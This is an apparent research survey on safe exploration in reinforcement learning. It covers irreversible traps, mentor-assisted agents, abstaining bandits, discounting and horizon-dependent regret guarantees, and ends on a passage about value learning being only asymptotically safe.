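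A Bayesian agent can be unsafe even if the theorem does not apply to it. Suppose that staying pays 0.5 per step, and that an untried, irreversible action leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 on every step thereafter. The agent takes the action if it thinks the good outcome is more likely than not, so it will accept what it believes is a 49% chance of getting no reward ever again. If its prior is wrong about the action, the real chance may be much higher. A dogmatic prior built around a safe policy would keep the agent safe, but that safety would come from the designer's choice of policy.

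### Does the result condemn exploration or the criterion?

One of the paper's authors wrote in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or some other trusted party should explore instead. The paper compares this to parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

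A commenter asked why the conclusion was not to replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality. The author replied that the simplest version of the parenting idea already includes a Bayes-optimal agent. But almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal is little help in predicting how much it will explore or learn. The Bayesian agent makes a better trade-off between learning and safety than the asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right one. If a parent can steer the agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe, the designer might as well use that help.

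Another commenter objected that people do not need such exhaustive exploration, because they know that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. The author answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. Slowing down dangerous areas of science would be choosing safety. Another reader argued that some exploration is safe enough, as when people try unfamiliar food without knowing whether they will like it, because they are confident that it will not kill them.

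That last objection seems right as far as it goes, and the theorem does not contradict it. An agent that tries only actions it has good reason to think harmless can learn a lot, but it is not asymptotically optimal, because it never tests actions that look fatal. The proof shows that survival conflicts with one particular guarantee, so it counts directly against that guarantee. Leike and Hutter had already doubted that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, partly because BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The broader claim that "exploration isn't safe" needs the further premise that an agent acting alone often cannot tell which untried actions are fatal.

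One commenter said that even weak asymptotic optimality is too strong a goal, and asked what useful guarantees could be proved instead without falling back on maximising expected utility. The author did not think there was a good answer, and could suggest only the paper's result about Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually does at least as well as that mentor. Plaut and colleagues later proved a guarantee that also relies on a mentor, for agents that can transfer what they learn between similar states. The commenter considered comparing the agent only with strategies too simple to encode the single best answer, or with a restricted class such as fast algorithms. The problem with the second idea is that a fast algorithm can still pick the best answer by luck, so an agent measured against the luckiest algorithm in the class would again have to try everything.

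## What an agent cannot learn safely on its own

An agent that starts out knowing nothing about an action must try it to find out on its own whether it is harmless, and if the action is fatal, the agent cannot recover from that first try.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent has two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 at every later step, but the agent has no information about which is which. Hutter described this problem in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* later named it "HeavenHell".

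The best possible guarantee is easy to work out. Let the agent choose the first action with probability $p$ and then run for $T$ steps. Its expected reward is $pT$ if that action leads to heaven and $(1-p)T$ if it leads to hell. The agent can guarantee only the smaller of the two, so the best it can do is

$$\max_p\,\min\{p,\,1-p\}\,T=\frac{T}{2},$$

which it gets by flipping a fair coin. A policy without randomness guarantees nothing, because for every such policy there is an environment in which it earns 0 while the best policy earns $T$. The coin flip improves the average, but any single run still gets everything or nothing. The lifetime risk is one half, and the expected regret of $T/2$ grows in proportion to the length of the run.

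A safe third action does not solve the problem. If it gives a reward of 0.4 per step and leaves the other two available, the agent can avoid hell with certainty by always taking it, but then earns 0.6 less per step than it would in heaven. A clue that points to the right action 99% of the time reduces expected regret to $0.01T$, which is still linear. To get sublinear regret, the agent would need clues that are more reliable the longer it has to run.

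### Three kinds of assumption

No agent can solve Heaven or Hell unaided, so every useful guarantee needs an assumption that rules the problem out. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent has outside help.

Resets and communicating MDPs make errors recoverable by giving the agent a way back. A less obvious method is to change how errors count. Asymptotic optimality does this by judging an agent only from its current situation onward. Hutter had proposed something similar right after presenting the Heaven or Hell example, suggesting that entering hell count as one wrong decision rather than as the loss of $T$ rewards.

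A little prior knowledge can be enough to avoid danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. They need to know very little about tigers to see which is safer. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) argues that some prior knowledge is indispensable in high-risk environments. Much of the formal work assumes far more, such as a complete list of the catastrophic actions or a policy already known to be safe.

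Outside help usually comes from a mentor. An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking one question of a mentor who knows the answer. But an agent that meets millions of different situations cannot ask about all of them, so it has to judge when an earlier answer applies to a new situation.

### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that this judgement can fail badly even under favourable conditions. They use their survival model, in which each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent does not see this payoff, but when it asks for help, it learns which action the mentor would take in the current situation.

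They assume that the mentor's answers carry over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two situations, each described by a list of numbers, let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Local generalization means that there is a constant $L$ such that, for all $x$, $x'$ and $t$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

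The left-hand side is how much the chance of survival on that step changes when an agent in $x$ uses the mentor's answer for $x'$ instead of the one for $x$. If $L=1$ and the two situations are 0.001 apart, using the answer for $x'$ lowers that chance by at most 0.001.

The theorem applies to any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. In the worst case, the agent's expected regret goes to 1 as $T$ grows. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's, so a regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is certain not to. The result holds even if the situations are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

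The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. There are two actions, and a separate coin flip for each section decides which is right throughout that section. The right action has a payoff of exactly 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls towards the middle at the steepest rate that $L$ allows, reaching a minimum of $1-L/(2f)$. Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other, and it can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

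The proof needs enough sections that the agent cannot ask about all of them, but fewer sections than steps. If there were as many sections as steps, mistakes would carry too little risk. With $L=1$, an agent that was wrong on every step would still survive with a probability of at least about $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%. The proof therefore sets the number of sections, $f$, to roughly the square root of the product of the number of questions and the number of steps, which always lies between those two numbers.

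The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper by Plaut and colleagues, which has no worked numerical example. Suppose $L=1$, the run lasts $10^8$ steps, and the agent asks 10,000 questions. The proof's formula then gives $10^6$ sections, and the agent's questions reach at most 1% of them, which is few enough to ignore.

- The worst possible mistake, in the exact middle of a section, has a 5 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe.
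- The average mistake has half that chance, or $2.5\times10^{-7}$.
- The agent guesses wrong about half the time, which makes $5\times10^7$ mistakes.
- The chances of catastrophe add up to $5\times10^7\times2.5\times10^{-7}=12.5$.

The agent's chance of surviving is therefore about $e^{-12.5}$, or 4 in a million, while the mentor's is 1. The proof uses cautious estimates, and with these numbers its formula gives only an upper bound of about 46% on the agent's chance. But the theorem is about the limit, where the constants make no difference. If $q$ is the share of steps on which the agent asks, the illustrative calculation gives a survival probability of roughly $e^{-1/(8\sqrt q)}$. This is about 30% for an agent that asks on 1% of steps, and about $10^{-54}$ for one that asks on one step in a million.

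Each step here carries only a tiny risk, but the risks add up until the agent dies. The agent also cannot learn from experience which guesses are right. It visits each section about 100 times, and even if it guesses wrong on every visit, the total probability of a catastrophe there is only about 1 in 40,000. Surviving a section is therefore almost no evidence that the guess was right.

The construction's weak point is that the mentor's policy has no pattern. A real doctor or driver does not randomly reverse their judgement a million times along a scale. The proof needs a class of possible mentor policies with infinite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations to which policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Plaut and colleagues prove that asking on a vanishing share of steps can suffice if the mentor's policy belongs to a class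 simple enough to learn in ordinary settings. The theorem therefore shows that the agent cannot rely only on similarity between neighbouring situations and must also know something about the overall shape of the mentor's policy.

### An agent that can do nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always safely abstain. At each step, the agent sees a situation described by $n$ numbers and either abstains or commits. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing means following a policy that the agent learned earlier, and the reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

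The model is a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which actions affect the immediate reward but not later situations. There are no absorbing states, so a catastrophe is a loss too large to recover from. The most familiar situation is at the origin, where committing has a positive reward, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $L=1$ and the reward for committing is 1 at the origin, then at a distance of 3 it could be anything from −2 to 1.

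An agent that always abstains never improves, because it never learns what reward it would have received by committing. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) studies a learner with the same limitation, which doesn't see the correct answer when it abstains. But all misclassifications count equally in that paper, whereas in Liaw and Plaut's model one error can outweigh everything else.

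Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option at least once, which can be disastrous. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the average distance of the situations from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret.

The Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, shows how that can happen. Suppose the situations are single numbers $x$ from a standard Cauchy distribution and committing gives a reward of $1-|x|$. Half of all first situations are within 1 of zero, where committing does no harm. But the agent loses 1,000 or more in about 1 in 1,600 situations, and a million or more in about 1 in 1.6 million. Losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds about the same amount to the average loss, which is therefore infinite.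 The result also applies to an agent that commits on the first step with a fixed positive probability, or that abstains for a fixed number of steps before it commits blindly.

An agent can have infinite expected regret without being certain to face ruin. In this example, the typical agent loses nothing on its first step, and the average is infinite because rare runs have enormous losses. Whether a designer should care about that average depends on whether losses really can grow without limit. If the largest possible loss is 10 million, the expected loss on the first step is only about 10.

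Caution can also fail if every situation is unfamiliar, as a version of the Heaven or Hell problem with an added safe option shows. Suppose that all situations lie at a distance of $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is also the number of steps. In one world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it gives $1-LT$. With $L=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, a single commitment in the bad world loses 999, while abstaining throughout in the good world forgoes a reward of 1,000. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart without committing. If they are equally likely, its expected regret is at least 499.5 under any policy, and this minimum grows linearly with $T$.

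### A trusted region that grows with the horizon

Between these extremes, the agent can learn safely by starting with familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes. In each cube, the agent keeps committing until the rewards there show with high confidence that committing is harmful, then abstains in that cube for the rest of the run.

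Inside the ball, the agent experiments quite freely because no single commitment there can reduce its total reward by much more than $L\ln T$. For a run of a million steps with $L=1$, the radius is 13.8, so one mistake reduces the total by at most about 14, when that total might be as high as a million.

If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

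$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\cdot P\left(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is mostly the cost of experimenting inside the ball, and the second is the reward that the agent may give up by abstaining outside it. Both are sublinear, because the share of situations outside the ball goes to zero as the ball grows. With Cauchy-distributed situations this happens slowly: 4.6% of them fall outside in a run of a million steps, and 2.3% in a run of $10^{12}$.

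The guarantee is weak when situations have many dimensions. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $T$. Ignoring constant factors, the first term stays above $T$ until the run is about 25 million steps long if $n=1$, and until about $10^{99}$ steps if $n=5$. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this dependence on dimension and note that their algorithm wastes information. What the agent learns in one cube is evidence about neighbouring cubes, and good results near the edge of the ball could justify extending it, but the algorithm uses neither. The algorithm also needs $L$ and the noise level in advance.

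Simulations tested the algorithm on one-dimensional situations in runs of up to 500,000 steps. The situations came from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a standard Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing was either 1 in every situation $x$ or $1-|x|$. The baselines were an agent that always committed, one that always abstained, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that does not account for how unfamiliar a situation is.

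| Reward for committing | Normal situations | Cauchy situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | The cautious agent and UCB1 both did well | The cautious agent and UCB1 both did well |
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | The cautious agent and UCB1 both did well | The cautious agent did well, UCB1 did very badly |

Caution made a large difference only when committing was harmful far from the origin and the agent met such situations. With a normal distribution, extreme situations were too rare for UCB1's lack of caution to matter. Always abstaining was safe in all four cases but never performed well. In the Cauchy case with reward $1-|x|$, it forgoes an average reward of about 0.28 per step, or 140,000 over the longest run. The simulations illustrate the theory more than they test it, since the rewards were designed to satisfy its assumptions and the simulations included no other risk-sensitive algorithm.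 Liaw and Plaut could not find one that allowed a fair comparison.

The algorithm takes more risks as the horizon lengthens, because a longer run gives the agent more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut note that any error in their model can therefore be repaired over a long enough run. A loss of a million would be ruinous over a million steps but trivial over a trillion. The guarantee does not cover forbidden actions that lead to absorbing states, because the loss from such a trap grows with the length of the run.

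### When are two situations similar?

Both models assume local generalization, meaning that similar situations call for similar behaviour. Some such assumption is necessary. Without one, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be certain death, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even for some simple classes of mentor policies.

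Suppose that action 0 is right everywhere except in a short hidden interval, where it is fatal. The agent will visit the interval about 100 times in a run, and it asks for help on one step in 10,000. If the interval could be anywhere, the chance that the agent asks even once while inside it is at most about 1%. The agent will therefore almost certainly take action 0 there and die.

Local generalization rules this out by requiring danger to increase gradually. This is often realistic: driving slightly too fast is usually only slightly more dangerous, and it takes a larger increase in speed to go from safe to fatal. But many systems have sharp thresholds. At the edge of a cliff, moving a wheel a few centimetres can send a car over.

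Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answer this kind of objection with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot larger than 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single number would violate local generalization. A better description would place the two spots far apart because their risks differ. The agent only needs to be able to measure how far the present situation is from the relevant ones it has already asked about. It does not need to know this description or the value of $L$.

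This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy, since a suitable description nearly always exists. One can place any two situations far apart if they need different actions. But the agent has to measure distances in that description, and to do so correctly it must already be sensitive to the 3 mm threshold. It is hard to see how an agent that had never encountered the threshold could be sensitive to it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they describe building such a detector as a major open problem.

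A larger $L$ makes the assumption more plausible, because it allows danger to rise more steeply, but it also reduces the distance over which each answer can be used. With $L=1$, an agent that must keep the risk from borrowing an answer below one in a million can use that answer only within a distance of one millionth. On a line of length 1, half a million well-placed answers would cover every situation. In a cube with sides of length 1, more than $10^{17}$ would be needed.

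Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs gives some idea of how well real systems can measure similarity. Many methods measure how far a neural network's internal features for an input are from its features for the training data. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), such methods easily detect inputs far from the training data but do poorly on those close to it. They should therefore be more useful to Liaw and Plaut's agent, whose worst losses come from distant situations, than to an agent that must distinguish 3 mm from 3.1 mm.

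Distance in a network's features may not correspond to danger. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have errors that cannot be removed. A network learns features useful for its training task, and those features may be the same for a familiar input and an unfamiliar one. The best way to measure distance also depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which the designer does not have in advance. An agent could therefore meet a deadly situation whose features match those of a safe one, and it would neither abstain nor ask for help.

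Theoretical results on such detectors are also mixed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, though some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Under that standard, an agent facing irreversible actions may not know whether it has seen enough examples to trust its detector.

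## Guarantees in which caution grows with the time horizon

An agent still has some probability of entering a trap, because its mentor can make a fatal mistake, or the agent can misjudge when the mentor's earlier answers apply when reusing them. A designer who knows how long the agent will run can reduce that probability for longer runs, which allows some guarantees that no single policy can meet.

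### One policy for every horizon

An anytime policy has to do well at every time without knowing how long it will run. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of having entered a trap by step $s$, and the trap gives a reward of 0 per step where the best policy earns 1. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is then at least

$$p\,(T-s),$$

which grows in proportion to $T$ however small $p$ is. In the three-action example, an agent might have a lifetime risk of 1%, all of it in the first 1,000 steps. On average it loses at least 90 units of reward over 10,000 steps, 9,990 over a million and nearly 10 million over a billion. Nothing it learns later can bring its average regret below 0.01 per step in the long run. An anytime policy can have sublinear regret here only if its probability of ever taking action 0 is exactly zero.

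A horizon-dependent policy is a family of policies, one for each horizon. If the policy for horizon $T$ enters the trap with probability $1/\sqrt T$, its expected loss from the trap is at most $\sqrt T$. This bound is 1,000 over a million steps and 10,000 over a hundred million, so the bound per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Every policy in the family can still enter the trap, but the family has sublinear regret if its other losses are also sublinear. Policies for longer horizons can be more cautious because the losses from gathering evidence or asking for help are spread over more steps.

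### Learnability in the limit of long horizons

Vanessa Kosoy builds this idea into the definition of learning. Her 2017 forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward at step $n$ a weight of $e^{-n/t}$ and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. The parameter $t$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, so $t=100$ corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99. Let $U^{\pi}_\mu(t)$ be the expected total for policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and let $U^*_\mu(t)$ be the best any policy could achieve. A family of policies $\pi_t$, which she calls a metapolicy, learns a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

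$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left(U^*_\mu(t)-U^{\pi_t}_\mu(t)\right)=0 .$$

The class is learnable if some metapolicy learns it. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this criterion counts losses from the first step, so the loss from falling into a trap early still counts even if the agent acts as well as it can afterwards.

Letting the policy depend on $t$ can matter even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. Suppose an agent earns nothing while it prepares and can stop preparing only once. If it stops after $n$ steps, it earns $1-1/(n+1)$ on every later step. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, stopping after 100 earns about 9,802. As the horizon grows, the agent should prepare for longer, and its loss per step then goes to zero. An anytime policy either stops at some point and gives up a fixed share of reward on every later step, or never stops and earns nothing. Its regret is linear, even though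 a class containing only this environment is learnable. This cannot happen in a finite MDP that the agent knows, because a single policy is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons.

A long horizon does not make up for an agent's lack of knowledge. The Heaven or Hell pair is still not learnable, because at each value of $t$ the agent loses at least half the available reward in one of the two environments.

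Kosoy proves two results that make the definition convenient. First, a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The environments are put in a list, and the metapolicy is built from only the first few when $t$ is small and from more as $t$ grows. Second, if any metapolicy learns a countable class, so does a Bayesian agent whose prior gives every environment in the class some weight. The agent's average shortfall under the prior must go to zero, and its shortfall in an environment with prior weight $w$ is at most $1/w$ times that average, so it goes to zero too. This is consistent with AIXI's failures, because the class of all computable environments contains Heaven or Hell pairs and is therefore not learnable.

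### A mentor who sometimes errs

The post's main theorem concerns an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor who knows the environment and the reward function. The mentor may make mistakes, but an action that loses a fraction $\ell$ of the achievable future value must be at least $e^{\beta\ell}$ times less likely than the mentor's most likely action. The theorem requires $\beta$, which measures the mentor's reliability, to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

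A reader named Tom asked how this could keep the agent out of traps, since a mentor of this kind can give every action a positive probability, including the fatal one. Kosoy replied that the fatal action's probability goes to 0 as $t$ grows, and illustrated this with the three-action example. Action 0 loses practically all future value, so the mentor takes it with probability at most about $e^{-\beta}$. Action 1 loses only about $1/t$ of the total, so the mentor may take it almost as often as action 2.

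At the borderline, with $t=1{,}000$ and $\beta=100$, the mentor takes action 0 with a probability below $10^{-43}$ but takes action 1 on nearly half of all steps. A mentor acting alone would therefore earn only a little over half the available reward. The agent can do better by working out which action the mentor prefers and taking it every time, so it should not let the mentor decide everything.

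Tom then suspected that the agent would always ask the mentor if there was any chance of an infinitely bad outcome. Kosoy pointed out that no outcome in this framework is infinitely bad, since the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Tom used this to argue that the agent must have linear regret. The agent avoids traps mainly by asking the mentor, but the mentor takes every action of finite cost with positive probability. Since traps have a finite cost, the agent falls into them with positive probability.

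Kosoy answered that this reasoning assumes an anytime policy, for which a probability $p$ of entering a trap does force regret of at least the order of $pt$. But in her theorem, both the agent's policy and the mentor's depend on $t$. If the probability $p(t)$ of entering a trap goes to 0, then $p(t)\,t$ is sublinear.

The answer is correct, but Tom's conclusion still holds for any fixed pair of agent and mentor. The theorem covers a series of different agents, each built for its own horizon, and the risk can be positive at every particular horizon. It does not guarantee that an agent left running beyond its horizon will stay out of traps.

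The reply also relies mostly on the mentor to avoid fatal mistakes, and changing the agent's discount parameter does not make the mentor less likely to make them. Suppose each of the mentor's answers has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, however long the horizon, and the agent asks $t^{2/3}$ questions over $t$ steps. The risk from those answers is about 1% at $t=10^6$ and 63% at $t=10^9$, and it approaches 1 as the horizon grows. The agent is still safer than the mentor would be acting alone, since a billion decisions by the mentor would almost certainly include a fatal one.

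However, the theorem requires more reliability than the example needs. If the agent asks roughly $t^{2/3}$ questions, the hazard per answer only has to fall faster than $t^{-2/3}$, which is one in 10,000 when $t$ is a million. The extremely small figures arise because a single parameter, $\beta$, governs both fatal and trivial errors. The condition is mild for trivial errors. Kosoy notes that if rewards depend only on the latest action and observation, a mentor whose short-term errors are equally common at every horizon has a $\beta$ that grows like $t$, which is more than enough.

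### Where the exponent of two thirds comes from

A commenter under the post explained that the exponent comes from balancing two kinds of loss. The agent acts alone when it expects some action to lose less than a threshold amount of future value, and asks otherwise. The threshold is $t^{-1/x}/\beta$, with $x$ still to be chosen.

An agent that acts alone for about $t$ steps can lose up to $t$ times the threshold, or $t^{1-1/x}/\beta$. It loses at most about $1/\beta$ when it asks a question, because the mentor may choose a slightly worse action than the best one. In the proof, each question also yields information of at least order $t^{-2/x}$. A finite list of possible environments limits how much the agent can learn in total, so it asks at most about $t^{2/x}$ questions and loses at most about $t^{2/x}/\beta$ by asking them.

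A lower threshold reduces the first loss and increases the second. They balance when $1-1/x=2/x$, which gives $x=3$. Both losses are then of the order of

$$\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta},$$

and this goes to 0 only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

A more familiar argument gives the same number in the three-action example. At the borderline, the mentor prefers action 2 to action 1 by a factor of about $1+t^{-1/3}$. Detecting a bias of size $b$ in a coin takes about $1/b^2$ flips, so detecting this preference takes about $t^{2/3}$ answers from the mentor.

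These guarantees are about very long horizons. For the six possible labellings of the three actions, the proof bounds the expected number of questions by about $323\,t^{2/3}$. This bound is below $t$ only when $t$ exceeds about 34 million, so at shorter horizons it does not rule out asking at every step.

### What a discount hides

Discounting can make an agent that is certain to destroy itself look almost perfect. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes the forbidden action and 0 from then on, with a constant hazard $h$. The probability that it is still earning at step $k$, counting from 0, is $(1-h)^{k+1}$. Its value is therefore

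$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(1-h)^{k+1}=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-h)}{1-\gamma(1-h)},$$

and the loss compared with a perfectly safe agent is

$$\frac{h}{1-\gamma+\gamma h}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a hazard of one in a million, the loss is 0.01% of value. The lifetime risk is 1. Raising the discount factor with the same hazard gives:

| Discount factor | Steps that matter, roughly | Value lost | Lifetime risk |
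|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.999999 | 1 million | 50% | 100% |
| 0.99999999 | 100 million | 99% | 100% |

The loss is also the probability that the agent takes the forbidden action before the run ends, if after every step the whole run has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending for reasons unrelated to the agent. A discounted objective penalizes the agent for that risk but does not count the risk of anything that would happen afterwards.

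The loss vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1 only if the hazard $h$ shrinks faster than $1-\gamma$, so that $h/(1-\gamma)$ goes to 0. With $h = (1-\gamma)/10$, the loss stays at about 9%, whereas with $h = (1-\gamma)^2$ it is about $1-\gamma$ and so vanishes.

But with a constant hazard of $(1-\gamma)^2$, every agent in the family still has a lifetime risk of 1. The family can learn its environment in Kosoy's sense even though each member will eventually take the forbidden action. Her criterion controls the risk only within the horizon, so a designer who also cares about what happens later has to separately limit the sum of the hazards.

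Even an agent with perfect knowledge can choose a policy that eventually destroys it. Suppose it can earn 0.9 per step safely, or 1 per step with a constant probability of being destroyed at each step. At $\gamma=0.99$ it prefers the risky option if this hazard is below about 1 in 900, and at $\gamma=0.9999$ if it is below about 1 in 90,000. The longer horizon therefore makes the largest hazard it will accept about a hundred times smaller. In either case, if the hazard is positive but below the threshold, the optimal policy takes the risk at every step, and the agent is eventually destroyed with probability 1.

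### Sublinear and subconstant regret

Survival requires a stricter standard than reward. Total regret of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps is a good result for reward. But if an agent has a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of dying at each step, which also adds up to $\sqrt T$, its probability of surviving all $T$ steps is only about $2\times10^{-44}$ when $T = 10{,}000$.

This is why the survival model of Plaut and colleagues requires the total regret itself to go to zero as the horizon $T$ grows, a standard called subconstant regret. Within a single run the total can never fall, because every step adds zero or more when the agent cannot beat its mentor. Plaut and colleagues explain in their paper on MDPs that the total shrinks when agents are built for longer horizons. Such an agent behaves differently from the first step onward, and they call choosing its parameters according to $T$ "the key to subconstant regret".

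An anytime policy can therefore have subconstant regret against such a mentor only if it makes no costly errors. If its expected shortfall is 0.001 by step 500, its total shortfall is at least 0.001 for every longer horizon. This does not rule out sublinear regret, as long as errors are recoverable.

Plaut and colleagues connect the two standards for multichain MDPs. They prove that if an agent's total shortfall in the survival model is at most $R(T)$ in every case the model allows, its regret in reward is at most $(T+1)R(T)$. Intuitively, an error that takes the agent off the mentor's path can lose at most the reward from the remaining steps. Regret in reward is therefore sublinear if $R(T)$ goes to zero, but if $R(T)$ only stays below 1%, the theorem does not rule out a loss of 1% of all reward, however long the run.

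Plaut and colleagues choose the survival payoffs in the proof to track differences between the states that the agent and the mentor are likely to reach, so the payoffs need not describe literal deaths. An agent that does well for every possible choice of payoffs cannot drift far from the states the mentor would reach, including good ones that the agent might otherwise have missed.

### Restarting when the horizon is unknown

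A designer often does not know how long an agent will run. The doubling trick is the usual way to turn a fixed-horizon algorithm into an anytime policy. It runs the algorithm as if the horizon were $T_0$ steps, then restarts it from scratch with a horizon of $2T_0$, then $4T_0$, and so on.

Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out when restarting an algorithm with successively longer horizons preserves its regret guarantee. In their setting, the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, and its choices don't affect later rewards. If the original algorithm has regret at most of order $T^a$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1, the restarted one does too, with a larger constant. For $\sqrt T$, the constant rises by a factor of about 3.4. The order is preserved because the last few periods account for most of the regret.

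By their formula, the factor grows as $a$ falls. It is about 15 at $a=0.1$ and grows without bound as $a$ approaches 0. Doubling cannot preserve a logarithmic bound. If the original algorithm's regret is at least of order $\log T$, the restarted algorithm's is at least of order $(\log T)^2$. They show that horizons with much faster growth can preserve the logarithmic bound.

Subconstant regret is a case beyond this range, because the exponent is negative. Suppose the risk over a run of $T$ steps is at most $cT^{-a}$ for some positive $a$. The limits for all the periods of an endless run add up to

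$$cT_0^{-a}\left(1+2^{-a}+4^{-a}+\cdots\right)=\frac{cT_0^{-a}}{1-2^{-a}}.$$

For situations described by a single number, Plaut and colleagues' MDP paper gives $a=1/4$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The limits for all periods then add up to 6.3 times the limit for the first period. If that first limit is 0.1%, the lifetime risk is at most 0.63%.

This guarantee is useful, and an agent built for a fixed horizon lacks it if nobody switches it off in time. But the total risk does not go to zero. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of entering a trap in the first period, that 0.1% stays in the total forever, and regret in reward is at least of the order of $0.001\,T$. Restarting therefore turns a vanishing risk into a small constant one, and sublinear regret into linear regret. Making the periods grow faster cannot help, because the agent has already taken the early risk.

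A designer can make the constant arbitrarily small by lengthening the first period. With $a=1/4$ and $c=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, a lifetime risk below 1% requires a first period of about 160 billion steps. The agent has to begin with the caution suited to a run of that length, but it can become useful before the period ends.

Plaut and colleagues remark that their algorithms need to know the time horizon $T$, but that standard doubling arguments remove this requirement. This is true for the part of their method that only counts wrong predictions, because those errors have no lasting effect. For the part that avoids catastrophe, doubling guarantees only a bounded risk instead of the vanishing risk in their theorem, and sublinear regret in MDPs no longer follows.

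MDPs pose a second difficulty. The usual proof adds up the regret from each period, and each period's guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts that period in the same state. If the agent falls into a trap in the first period, both it and the imaginary mentor start the second period there. Both then earn nothing, so the agent's regret for that period is zero. The sum therefore omits the reward that a mentor acting from the beginning would have earned in later periods.

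Liaw and Plaut make the same remark about doubling. It is sound in their model, where the agent's actions do not affect which situations it meets and the bound on its total regret grows with $T$. Kosoy makes no claim about restarts, and states that the algorithm in her 2019 paper is not an anytime algorithm. The algorithm discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which has to shrink as the discount factor approaches 1.

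### Asymptotic safety and lifetime safety

In the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen asks whether a designer can hope for more than good behaviour in the limit. Cohen supposes that value learning has been solved, so that an agent correctly infers from its observations what people would want on reflection. Given the right evidence, such an agent can come to believe almost anything about human values, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that every human would be better off dead.

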